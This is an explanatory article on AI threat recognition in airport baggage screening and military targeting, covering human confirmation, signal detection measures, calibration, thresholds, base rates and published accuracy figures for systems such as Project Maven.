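# AI Threat Recognition and Human Confirmation in Military and Security Screening

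## What do the machine and the human each decide?

AI threat recognition uses software to label objects, people or places as dangerous or harmless from sensor data such as X-ray images or camera footage. Airports use it to screen baggage, some schools use it with their cameras and at entrances, and armed forces use it to find targets. In most settings, a person must accept or reject the label before anyone opens a bag, stops a visitor or fires a weapon. This step is called human confirmation. Software that recommends an identification or action but leaves a person free to refuse it is called a decision-support system.

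The division is simplest at an airport checkpoint, where the explosives detector determines whether any region of a bag's X-ray image resembles explosive material, and the officer at the screen, the screener, decides whether the bag may go to the gate. If the detector alarms, a coloured frame marks the suspect region on the image. The screener has a few seconds to clear the bag or send it to secondary search, where staff swab it for traces of explosive and open it by hand. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) report in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* that current detectors flag 75 to 90 percent of explosives, along with 6 to 20 percent of the bags that contain none. These detectors find only explosives, so the screener must spot guns and knives without help unless the airport also runs software that recognises weapons by their shape, which CASRA, a Swiss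 centre for research on security screening, describes as a newer addition.

In a 2021 radio interview, General Mike Murray, then head of the US Army's Futures Command, imagined software that labels the type of vehicle in a tank gunner's sights, and so in effect marks it as an enemy or not. The gunner decides whether the label is right and pulls the trigger. Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, built a critique of military AI around this hypothetical. Like the screener, the gunner accepts or rejects the software's label. But a screener who wrongly accepts it delays a passenger by a few minutes, because the search that follows will correct the mistake, while no later check can correct the gunner's.

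### Counting right and wrong labels

A yes/no label has four possible outcomes. It is a hit when the software flags a real threat and a miss when the software passes one. Flagging a harmless item is a false alarm, and passing one is a correct rejection. The counts below are for 2,400 bags, 100 of which contain explosives, and use the rates that Huegli and colleagues set for the detector in their simulation.

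| | Software flags the bag | Software passes the bag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive in the bag | 75 hits | 25 misses | 100 |
| No explosive in the bag | 207 false alarms | 2,093 correct rejections | 2,300 |
| Total | 282 | 2,118 | 2,400 |

The hit rate is the share of threats that the software flags, here 75 percent. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless bags that it flags, here 207 of 2,300, or 9 percent. Prevalence is the share of bags that hold a threat, here about 4 percent. Prevalence is naturally far lower at real checkpoints, but airports raise it to between 2 and 4 percent by adding pictures of weapons to bag images and by running covert tests. When threats are rare, people flag a smaller share of both threats and harmless bags.

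This detector labels 90 percent of the bags correctly, but only 75 of its 282 alarms are real, which gives a positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are real threats) of 27 percent. Some authors call the other 73 percent the "false alarm rate", which makes the denominator all alarms rather than all harmless bags. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*, where they report a rate of 37.4 percent for software they ran on baggage images from a hub airport. Recalculated as a share of harmless bags, the rate is 19.7 percent.

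Signal detection theory explains why hit rate and false alarm rate tend to rise and fall together. Each image yields some strength of evidence for a threat, either as a screener's impression or as a score from the software. Images with threats yield stronger evidence on average than images without, but the two ranges overlap, so no threshold separates them cleanly. The observer flags every image whose evidence is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms, so where to set it depends on how much harm a missed threat or a false alarm would do.

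Sensitivity, written d′, expresses how well an observer separates threats from non-threats, whatever the threshold. The standard version assumes that the evidence from each kind of image follows a bell curve and that the two curves have equal width. Sensitivity is then the distance between their centres in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For the detector in the table, d′ is 0.67 + 1.34, or about 2.0. Suppose the airport lowered the threshold until the detector flagged 20 percent of harmless bags. With d′ unchanged, it would flag 88 percent of the explosives. A higher hit rate can therefore come from a better detector or from a lower threshold.

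Real baggage does not quite fit the assumption of equal widths. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) instructed 31 professional screeners to reject bags more readily. The screeners' d′ fell, although their skill had presumably stayed the same. This may be because some prohibited items are much harder to see than others, which widens the curve for dangerous bags. Sterchi and colleagues recommend always reporting a second measure that allows for unequal widths. Without it, a difference in d′ between two observers with very different thresholds may be an artefact.

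### Following the label and refusing it

Compliance means acting on the machine's alarm, and reliance, in the narrow sense, means trusting the machine when it gives no alarm. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) measures compliance as the share of images with an alarm that the participant rejected, and reliance as the share of images without an alarm that the participant cleared. Neither measure depends on whether the software was right. A screener who searches all 282 flagged bags in the table has perfect compliance but makes 207 needless searches. If she also clears every unflagged bag, her reliance is perfect too, but she lets 25 explosives through.

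Automation bias is following a machine's output when the available evidence should have led the person to reject it. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's output although it is at least as reliable as the alternative. Unlike compliance and reliance, both terms imply that the person made a mistake, so applying them takes some care. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public to identify aircraft in pictures, with advice from a simulated AI. They coded switching to wrong advice as automation bias and rejecting right advice as algorithm aversion, and counted only the easier trials, where participants could check the advice against the picture. That restriction fits the definition of automation bias well, but the coding of algorithm aversion fits its definition less closely. Half of the advice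 conditions contained wrong advice, while the cadets had averaged 77 percent correct in practice, so a cadet who trusted his own judgment over the advice was not obviously making a mistake, even when the advice was right.

### Three meanings of "sequential"

Writers on screening often call the process sequential, but they can mean quite different things by it. In the simplest sense, items arrive one after another. Each bag gets its own verdict, though earlier bags may influence how the screener treats the next one.

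Evidence about a single object can build up over several frames, as when a camera follows someone across a platform. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), an experiment with 33 participants, used image sequences of this kind. Participants learned that the software had correctly concluded that a sequence contained people, then saw ellipses over the people it had detected. In one type of sequence, every person in every image had an ellipse, while the other types varied the software's accuracy. Software can therefore be right about a whole sequence but miss people in single frames, so a hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts frames or objects.

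"Confirmation" can also describe the order of the stages, with the human acting after the machine. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) called the person in this position an alerted monitor and identified the role in factories, cockpits and power plant control rooms. An automated subsystem watches the process and sounds an alarm when the person is needed. The rule for passing cases to the person therefore determines which of the machine's errors that person sees.

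### What each kind of confirmation can catch

People use "human confirmation" for several arrangements that give the person very different things to look at.

The person may judge first and see the label afterwards, an order that *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls human-first. In a study by Kahn and colleagues that used this order, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the adversary's, based on its wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail. They then saw the recommendation with a reminder of their own answer, which they confirmed or revised. Because the person examines every item, they can catch the machine's misses as well as its false alarms. This order also leaves a record of the person's judgment before the machine could influence it.

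Having the human judge first works only if the human has something to check the machine's opinion against. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used this order in a simulation. Participants saw eight pictures for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with an enemy or an ally symbol. One picture then came back without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and chose whether to launch a simulated missile. When the robot disagreed, they had only their memory to check its opinion against.

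When the label appears before or with the image, as in cabin-baggage screening with a detector, the person still sees every item and can in principle catch both kinds of error. But she doesn't get a fresh look, because the coloured frame has already drawn her eye to one region and away from the rest. The order also affects how often people agree with the machine. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), a radiology study, participants who had to commit to a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was accurate.

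In a narrower arrangement, the person sees only the alarms. Screeners of checked baggage, for example, get only the images on which the explosives detector has alarmed. They can dismiss false alarms, but they can't catch bags the detector missed because they never see those images. Huang and colleagues studied 33,819 airport bags that inspectors had already ruled on in the ordinary way. They later ran detection software on the same images, had an expert judge who was right, and calculated what various combinations of inspectors and software would have produced. The software missed 339 of the 8,627 bags that should have been stopped, and a person reviewing only alarms would not have seen any of them. The inspectors had correctly cleared 4,473 of the software's 4,952 false alarms, but they had also cleared 840 bags that it had rightly flagged. If they had made the same decisions when reviewing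 alarms, misses would have risen from 339 to 1,179. Huang and colleagues' published total for this arrangement counts the 840 as caught, which contradicts their own case-by-case table.

They also analyzed the reverse, in which the person reviews only the bags the software has passed. This recovers the 339 misses but leaves all 4,952 false alarms uncorrected.

Alarms can be reviewed on a screen or by searching the bag. In some countries, the screener decides from the image whether a highlighted area is harmless. In others, according to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 22* (2019), every bag with an explosives alarm goes straight to secondary search. The officer there still doesn't see the bags in which the machine missed a threat, but she opens and swabs the flagged bag, which gives her evidence beyond the image that set off the alarm.

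The weakest arrangement is a bare veto, in which the machine's label takes effect unless somebody stops it in time. Strictly, this is not confirmation, because nobody has to accept the label. A person who sees only the pending actions can stop a false alarm if she notices it in time, but she can do nothing about a miss. What happens when she does not respond is crucial. In the experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues, 20 seconds without an answer counted as clearing the bag, whereas under a veto over a strike, the same delay would let the strike go ahead.

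### What counts as a threat

So far "threat" has meant whatever the software looks for, but that includes different kinds of things, and a person can check some of them more fully than others.

At a checkpoint, a threat is a prohibited object, and most prohibited objects are not weapons. Of the 9,011 bags that Huang and colleagues' inspectors rejected, 7,400 contained power banks, while knives were among the rare categories that together made up 1.6 percent. A person can usually confirm a power bank or a knife by looking, since both have recognisable outlines. Explosives are harder to confirm. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that the colours of an X-ray image sort materials into only three classes by atomic number, and most explosives share the lowest class with other materials. A bomb-maker can also build the charge into a laptop or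 phone, which, according to *A Benchmark Dataset for Concealed Improvised Explosive Device Detection*, can then be mistaken for an ordinary one.

An enemy vehicle or aircraft is also identified largely by its shape. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, participants could verify the answer from three visible features, but not in the harder trials, when one feature was hidden.

Under the law of armed conflict, whether a person or building is a lawful target depends on what the person does or what the building is used for. A house can look the same from above whether a family or a headquarters occupies it. According to Jatho and Kroll, a human who recognises a target also discerns why it might be one, whereas software matches patterns without access to the reason. The train experiment made the same distinction in a civilian setting, where participants were told that the software could detect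 people but could not assess whether they might step onto the tracks.

Some military systems use more than images to recommend whom to target. Kahn and colleagues describe Israel's Gospel and Lavender as systems that generate targeting recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants. An officer who looks at an image of the person named can perhaps confirm that it shows the right man, but whether he is a combatant depends on the records used to label him one. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*, a commentary that defends current American practice, says that analysts verify the intelligence and lawyers review it before a commander decides. If so, those reviews are the confirmation that matters, and their value depends on whether the reviewers can open the underlying file and have time to read it.

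## How does a machine classify an object as a threat?

Threat-recognition software goes through much the same steps whatever the sensor. It cleans up the data, picks out regions that might contain something of interest, scores each one and flags those above a threshold. An error at any step can produce a wrong label, and the label alone doesn't show which step went wrong.

### From sensor to label

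An X-ray scanner measures how strongly the contents of a bag absorb X-rays, usually at two energies, to show the objects' outlines and roughly what they are made of. A computed tomography (CT) scanner measures this absorption from many angles and calculates a three-dimensional image, so objects that overlap in a flat picture appear separately. Video cameras record light. Radar records radio echoes, from which software can calculate an object's distance and speed. Side-scan sonar records sound echoes from the seabed, and a mine typically appears in the image as a bright spot with a shadow behind it. A satellite image covers far more ground than any of these, but a vehicle may occupy very few of its pixels.

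The software then searches the data for regions that may contain a threat. Hassan, Shafay and colleagues (2020) describe a typical sequence for baggage in *Meta-Transfer Learning Driven Tensor-Shot Detector for the Autonomous Localization and Recognition*. Their detector smooths the X-ray image to remove noise and strengthens faint edges, so that items that blend into the background aren't lost beside prominent ones. A neural network then suppresses the edges of ordinary contents and keeps those that may belong to a threat. The software draws a box around each remaining shape, discards near-duplicate boxes, and passes the rest to a classifier, which assigns each one to a category such as gun or knife. In a two-stage design like this, an object that the first stage misses never reaches the classifier. Other detectors propose and classify regions in a single pass.

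The classifier is usually a neural network. It passes the pixels of a region of the image through many layers of weighted sums and produces one number per category, typically between 0 and 1. If the number for "gun" is above a threshold, the software displays the label "gun". Explosives detectors depend more on estimates of density and material than on shape, but they also compare a number with a threshold.

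Military systems present the result in a similar way. The US military's Maven Smart System shows potential targets inside a yellow box on live drone or satellite imagery, and an analyst reviews the label, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The recognition models come from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with drone video. The Smart System, built mainly by the software company Palantir, displays the models' output alongside other intelligence.

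### What the training data contribute

Developers train a neural network to recognise a gun by giving it many images that people have labelled, rather than by programming in a description. A training procedure adjusts the network's weights until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. *MWI Autonomy Papers 2* (2026), published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, compares this to a child learning to tell car brands apart. More examples allow finer distinctions, but only up to a point. According to the same paper, algorithms can search on a larger scale than people, though not necessarily more accurately, and they help only where the objects have definable signatures.

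The network learns whatever separates the labelled groups in its training images, including features unrelated to the threat. If nearly all the tanks in those images stand on sand, a sandy background may raise the score for "tank". Wrong labels also harm training, because the training procedure treats them as correct.

Good labels have been hard to get. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on Project Maven in 2026, told The Wire China that the team began with several years of old drone footage that it couldn't use. Volunteers from the armed services then labelled newer images, but their labels were inconsistent, and some volunteers were so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the images. Commercial firms did better, though their results varied. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over much of Maven's image recognition, now has a $700 million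 contract for labelling alone.

Real threats are also scarce in the data, so developers sometimes make artificial ones. For the mine detection experiment in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021), Knocton, Hunter and colleagues inserted synthetic mines into sonar images of the seafloor, matching the noise in each image and accounting for shadow length and brightness. The same technique can supply training images, though a network may then learn to recognise traces of the insertion instead of the mine. In baggage screening, Hassan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that existing detectors needed extensive training images from every type of scanner, which they considered infeasible to collect. They designed their own detector to work across scanners without full retraining.

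### Why a score is not a probability

A threat score is calibrated if about 80 percent of the items that receive 0.8 are threats, about 30 percent of those that receive 0.3, and so on. Only testing can establish whether a score of 0.8 means an 80 percent chance of a threat. Training pushes scores towards the labels of 0 or 1, and large networks often end up with more extreme scores than their accuracy justifies. To check for this, developers group labelled test images by score and compare each group's average score with its share of threats. They can then fit a correction that converts raw scores into the observed shares.

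Even a calibrated score is accurate only where threats are as common as they were in the images used to calibrate it. Suppose half the test images contained threats, and so did 80 percent of the images that scored 0.8. An image with a threat was then four times as likely to get that score as an image without one. At a checkpoint where one bag in 1,000 holds a threat, the same score gives odds of 4 to 999, or a probability of about 0.4 percent.

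An uncalibrated score can still rank bags from least to most suspicious, so engineers can set a workable threshold by trying several on labelled images. The score becomes a problem when an operator reads it as a probability, or when software combines it with other evidence as if it were one.

### Where to set the threshold

Decision theory gives a rule for choosing the threshold. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed evidence if the object is a threat, divided by its probability if the object is harmless. The software should flag an object when

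likelihood ratio > [P(harmless) / P(threat)] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

The rule comes from comparing the expected value of flagging an object with that of passing it. Flagging brings the value of a hit if the object is a threat, or the cost of a false alarm if it is harmless. Passing brings the cost of a miss if the object is a threat, or the value of a correct rejection if it is harmless. Flagging has the higher expected value when the odds of a threat, given the evidence, exceed the second bracket. By Bayes' rule, those odds equal the likelihood ratio multiplied by P(threat)/P(harmless), and dividing both sides by this factor gives the formula.

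Suppose one bag in 1,000 contains an explosive, and that the benefit of detecting an explosive plus the harm of missing one is 5,000 times the benefit of clearing a harmless bag plus the harm of flagging one. The threshold is then 999/5,000, or about 0.2, so the airport should flag a bag even when a harmless bag is almost five times as likely as one with an explosive to produce the same evidence. Designers accept many false alarms because a search takes minutes, while a missed bomb may kill hundreds of people.

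Naval mine detection follows the same reasoning. According to Knocton and colleagues, the software that marks mine-like objects in sonar images typically runs at a low threshold, because a missed mine is so costly. Navies don't release the actual settings, so the experiment used a simulated detector with two:

| | False alarms | Misses | Images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 12% | 22% | 83% |
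| Lower threshold | 24% | 10% | 83% |

Sensitivity was about the same at both settings, with a d′ close to 2.0, so neither was better at telling mines from harmless objects. Half of the images contained a mine, so the first bracket of the formula equals 1. If the evidence follows the usual bell curves, the lower threshold corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 0.56, which is the best choice when the stakes for a mine are about 1.8 times those for a harmless object. If only one object in 100 were a mine, the same threshold would be best only if the stakes for a mine were about 175 times as high.

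Military planners' argument for using imperfect recognition at sea includes both brackets, without the mathematics. In Hendrix's interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Manson reports that planners expect to take more risk there, because a weapon that misses hits water, whereas in a city it hits civilians. She told Bateman in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that planners also imagine a defined area of sea which civilian ships have had time to leave. Almost everything still there would be hostile, so weaker evidence would be enough to act on. This argument depends on the civilians having left, which the software can't establish by recognising ships.

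Another weakness of the formula as a design guide is that it treats every false alarm as equally harmful, although operators may respond less carefully to the hundredth than to the first.

### Adding up evidence over several frames

Video provides multiple frames of an object, so the software can put off its decision until it has enough evidence. It can determine when to stop by using the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s. The software keeps a running total that starts at zero. For each frame, it adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is positive if the frame points to a threat and negative if it points to a harmless object. The software confirms a threat when the total reaches an upper threshold and clears the object when it reaches a lower one. While the total is between the thresholds, the software analyzes another frame.

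The designer sets the two thresholds by choosing how many errors to tolerate. With a limit of 1 percent on false alarms and 5 percent on misses, they are:

upper threshold = ln[(1 − 0.05) / 0.01] = ln 95 ≈ 4.55

lower threshold = ln[0.05 / (1 − 0.01)] ≈ −2.99

Suppose the detector flags 80 percent of frames that show a threat and 20 percent of frames that show a harmless object. Each flagged frame then adds ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, to the total, and each unflagged frame subtracts the same amount. When flagged frames outnumber unflagged ones by three, the total is 4.16, which is not quite enough to confirm a threat. A lead of four brings it to 5.55, which is enough. When unflagged frames lead by two, the total is −2.77, which is not low enough to clear the object, but a lead of three clears it.

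The total moves in whole steps, so it overshoots the thresholds, which makes errors rarer than the limits require. If the frames are independent, a detector that is wrong in one frame out of five will, under this rule, raise a false alarm on about 0.4 percent of harmless objects and miss about 1.6 percent of threats. It needs an average of six or seven frames to decide about a threat and five for a harmless object, which is a fraction of a second of video.

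That is too optimistic for most video, because consecutive frames are almost identical. If a shadow looks like a rifle in one frame, it will probably look like a rifle in the next. Suppose each frame has a 50 percent chance of repeating the previous verdict and otherwise gets a new, independent one. The detector still flags 80 percent of threat frames and 20 percent of harmless ones, so testing it on single frames would not reveal any change. But the same stopping rule now raises false alarms on about 8 percent of harmless objects and misses about 13 percent of threats, both well above the limits. If every frame repeats the first verdict, both error rates are 20 percent and the additional frames provide no new information.

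Developers can space the frames further apart, wait for a new viewing angle, or give each frame less weight. To choose that weight, they have to measure errors over whole sequences, with different objects in each.

Manson told Hendrix that Project Maven's first algorithms, which the team sent to Somalia, assessed each frame separately, so labels flickered on and off as the software found an object in one frame and lost it in the next. The algorithms also marked far too many things. The analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using them, until the team sent someone who understood the analysts' work to help adjust the display.

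### Why recognition fails

A classifier can only choose among the categories in its training data. If it encounters a new kind of object, it either scores the object low in every category and doesn't flag it, or scores it high in the category it most resembles. Manson told The Wire China that when American forces began using Maven to support Ukraine in 2022, its algorithms couldn't recognise tanks reliably. They also couldn't tell an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off, which made them useless for assessing damage after a strike.

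Some detectors are trained on ordinary items and flag anything that departs from them, so they do not need examples of every threat. Hassan and colleagues describe several that screen baggage. In principle, these detectors can catch a threat that no developer foresaw, but they also tend to raise false alarms on luggage that is unusual and harmless.

Algorithms also become less accurate at recognizing familiar objects when conditions change. Those that had become good enough in the desert dropped to 30 percent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was largely green. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent in the snow of Ukraine. The team collected more satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had the vendors retrain the algorithms. Performance recovered, but Manson points out that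 retraining took time, which an army may not have in the opening days of a war.

Even a detector with the right training can fail when images are poor. Some American drone boats under development have only one camera, and a drop of ocean spray on the lens can interrupt tracking of a ship. Clutter causes a similar problem in baggage screening. Hassan and colleagues found that detectors in 2020 could handle partly hidden items but still failed on heavily covered ones.

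Camouflage reduces the contrast between an object and its surroundings, so the software may never mark the region as a candidate. People have the same difficulty, and the software doesn't always do worse. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that during a live American raid, a Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

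An opponent may also try to deceive the system by making a threat look harmless or something harmless look like a threat. Ordinary test sets don't measure resistance to this because they contain no deliberate attempts to cause errors. The hit rate on such a test is therefore an optimistic estimate of how often the system will detect threats from an adversary who knows how it works.

Any of these failures can occur without producing a low score. A network can give a high score to an image unlike any in its training set, and a calibration done in the desert may not hold in snow. When conditions change, the same threshold no longer guarantees the same hit and false alarm rates.

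### Measured performance on baggage

Results for baggage-screening software depend heavily on the images and the measure. Hassan and colleagues tested their 2020 detector on two public collections totalling 1,067,381 scans. On one, they reported a mean average precision of 0.65. This measure averages, across item types, the share of the detector's boxes that are correct as its threshold is lowered to find more items. The results for the other collection use different measures: 94 percent of the detector's alarms were correct, and the published figures imply that it found about 98 percent of the prohibited items.

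In 2025, Huang and colleagues analysed airport images of real passengers' bags, which had more natural clutter than a laboratory would usually create. Their software had a hit rate of 96 percent and a false alarm rate of about 20 percent, which gives a d′ of about 2.6. But most of the rejected bags contained power banks, so the hit rate is weak evidence of how well the software would find a gun, and weaker evidence of how well it would find a concealed explosive.

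### Where Maven's 60 percent comes from

Writers on military AI often state that Maven is about 60 percent accurate, a figure that comes from a Bloomberg article Manson published in early 2024, after the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps showed her the system. In Nordot's retelling, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven was closer to 60 percent and fell to 30 percent in snow. *Maven, a System that Analyzes Satellite Data to Identify Targets* gives the same pair of numbers as success rates for identifying "objects", which makes a result about tanks sound general.

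The comparison leaves out false alarms, so the soldiers' apparent advantage may only mean that they were readier to say "tank". To take hypothetical rates, if the soldiers had also called 25 percent of other objects tanks, and Maven only 5 percent, Maven would have had the higher sensitivity, with a d′ of 1.9 against 1.7. The soldiers and Maven may also have had different amounts of time. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to judge its algorithms, partly because it had no human baseline, and that the team saw the comparison as unfair to software that could search areas no human could cover.

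Earlier figures differ. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, put accuracy at about 80 percent for people, vehicles and building types a week after combat trials began in the Middle East, at the end of 2017. Kraus, in his review of Manson's book, writes that Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time. Both can be true, because a detector may find 80 percent of the vehicles in a scene and still make more false detections than correct ones. "Accuracy" could refer to the share of objects found or the share of detections that are correct.

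Most of the later evidence has no numbers. Manson's 2026 interviews add results from the Philippines and Ukraine, but the Ukrainian results are from the early months of the war in 2022, before retraining, and may be the source of the 30 percent figure for snow. In 2023, the US military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese ships. Manson told Bateman that the resulting algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, and that the developers showed this to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the summer of 2025. But she reported that automatic target recognition on board the drones had not been successful, and she told The Wire China that accuracy was still not where anyone would want it.

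Officials have been more specific about Maven's speed than its accuracy. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* claims high accuracy for Maven's object recognition. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, the agency's director said that the best measure of a year's progress was how quickly the models turned images into detections, and that the delay had fallen by 80 percent in a year. Faster detection is useful to a commander, but it doesn't show that more of the labels are right. According to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*, the agency has an accreditation scheme that assesses the accuracy, reliability and security of such models. Publishing hit and false alarm rates from those assessments, by object and terrain, would largely settle how often the labels are right.

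The 60 percent figure is more than two years old, and neither CSIS nor Kraus gives a newer overall figure. The models have very likely improved on terrain covered by training data they have received since. It is harder to guess how they would perform on unfamiliar terrain, because earlier versions failed there.

### Language models in air operations

Large language models are now used alongside these recognition models. Manson told Bateman that in the war with Iran, they were speeding up the steps that follow target detection rather than finding targets through computer vision. A former Maven technology chief cited by CSIS said that language models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections and identify patterns over time. Any errors in those detections carry over to the language model, and its fluent summary may make them harder to notice.

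Multimodal language models accept images as well as text and could in principle identify a target directly, but published tests can differ greatly from that task. In a pilot study with the Brazilian Air Force, Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) tested a system that runs on a laptop without an internet connection. It retrieves passages from air force manuals, which a language model uses to answer an analyst's question. The system also accepts reconnaissance images, but the reported test consisted of ten text-only multiple-choice questions on electromagnetic waves and antennas, drawn from a manual for identifying radars and other electronic targets.

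The system answered eight of the ten questions correctly, the same as the lowest-scoring of the four analysts. The other three analysts got all ten right, although Dantas and colleagues describe the system as matching the human score. The system took 7.1 minutes when it gave only the letter of each answer, compared with an average of 26.5 minutes for the analysts. When it also had to give justifications, which the researchers consider essential for auditing its answers, it took 20.3 minutes. A smaller model was much faster but answered seven questions correctly without justifications and five with them.

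The scores come from ten questions and four analysts, too few to support a general comparison between people and machines. The models were also small ones from 2024 and early 2025, chosen to run on modest hardware, so the results are a poor guide to the best current systems. Dantas and colleagues say that they don't aim to automate target recognition. They also cite earlier research on aerial monitoring in which multimodal models made overconfident errors and gave interpretations that the images didn't support. If an analyst asks such a model for a confidence level, its answer in words may therefore be poorly calibrated too.

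## What does an error rate mean for the person who gets the alarms?

An operator who gets an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be real. That depends on prevalence, meaning how common real threats are among everything screened, as well as on the machine's hit rate and false alarm rate.

### How likely an alarm is to be real

Suppose a machine with a hit rate of 95 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent screens 100,000 items, 100 of which are threats. It flags 95 of the threats and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless items. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms are real, so the positive predictive value is 1.9 percent. An operator who searches every flagged item will find a threat about once in 54 searches.

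Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Let p be the prevalence, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate. Threats that the machine flags make up a fraction pH of all items, and harmless items that it flags make up (1 − p)F. Every alarm belongs to one group or the other, so

positive predictive value = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

A false alarm rate of 5 percent sounds low, but in this example there are 999 harmless items for every threat. The same machine does much better where threats are common:

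| Prevalence | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 5 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 50 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 500 | 4,500 | 68% |

An alarm from this machine has a likelihood ratio of H/F, or 19, so it multiplies the odds of a threat by 19. Odds of 1 to 999 become 19 to 999, and odds of 1 to 9 become 19 to 9. Half the alarms are real when one item in 20 is a threat.

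The absence of an alarm becomes less reassuring as threats become more common. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, about one unflagged item in 19,000 is a threat, compared with one in 172 at a prevalence of 1 in 10.

If half the items in a trial were threats, as in the sonar experiment by Knocton and colleagues, 95 percent of this machine's alarms would be real. Someone who expected the same at a checkpoint would commit the base-rate fallacy, which means ignoring how common threats are when judging how likely an alarm is to be real.

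Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to software that detects attacks on computer systems. He argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such software. With the 100,000 items, for example, a perfect hit rate would raise the positive predictive value only from 1.9 to 2.0 percent, whereas cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5 percent would raise it to 16 percent. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent.

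A better detector might achieve that. Raising the existing detector's threshold would too, but it would miss many more threats. If the evidence follows the usual bell curves, this machine's d′ is 3.3, and a threshold that flags only 0.1 percent of harmless items would catch 58 of the 100 threats. Only 37 percent of its alarms would be real, because the higher threshold also reduces the number of hits.

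How much a low positive predictive value matters depends on what happens after an alarm. The National Academies' *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2002) considers an agency that tests 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies, with a polygraph set to detect 80 percent of them. The test would catch eight spies, but if it wrongly flagged even 1 percent of the other employees, about 100 loyal people would also come under suspicion. The National Research Council points out in the 2003 book edition that the agency might then have to stall or sacrifice many valuable careers, or pay for long investigations to find the few real threats. An airport can tolerate 50 needless bag searches for every real find much more easily than an agency can tolerate 50 ruined careers.

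### How false alarms add up

Even a machine with few false alarms will produce one if it screens enough items. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among n harmless items is

1 − (1 − F)ⁿ

With a false alarm rate of 1 percent and 200 harmless items, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 percent, and the average number of false alarms is two. At a rate of 5 percent, the chance reaches 87 percent after about 40 items. Misses add up in the same way, so a machine with a 95 percent hit rate has a slightly less than even chance of catching every one of 14 threats.

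Errors often aren't independent. A pupil who carries the same laptop every day may set off a school's scanner every morning, while a classmate never does. The average number of false alarms stays the same, but they fall repeatedly on the same people, so fewer people experience one than the formula predicts.

Cameras require many more decisions than checkpoints do. Software that checks one frame per second makes 86,400 decisions a day. A false alarm rate of 0.01 percent per frame would produce eight or nine false alarms a day from each camera and more than 800 across 100 cameras. The software can merge repeated alarms about the same object, so fewer reach an operator. A camera's false alarm rate, like its hit rate, therefore depends on whether the vendor counts frames or objects.

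### How long the operator has for each alarm

The average time available for each alarm is

seconds per alarm = 3,600 × number of reviewers / alarms per hour

If the 100,000 items arrive over ten hours, the machine raises 509 alarms an hour, of which nine or ten are real. One reviewer has seven seconds for each. Giving every alarm 30 seconds would take five reviewers.

The average understates the delays, because alarms come in bursts. In the simplest queueing model, where alarms arrive at random and review times vary widely around their average, a single reviewer is busy 80 percent of the time when the average wait is four times as long as the average review. At 95 percent, the average wait is 19 times as long as the average review. If a checkpoint's staff have just enough time on average, a queue will therefore build up, and they'll have to hurry the reviews, hold up the line or let some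 items through unchecked. Frequent false alarms can also make operators trust the next alarm less.

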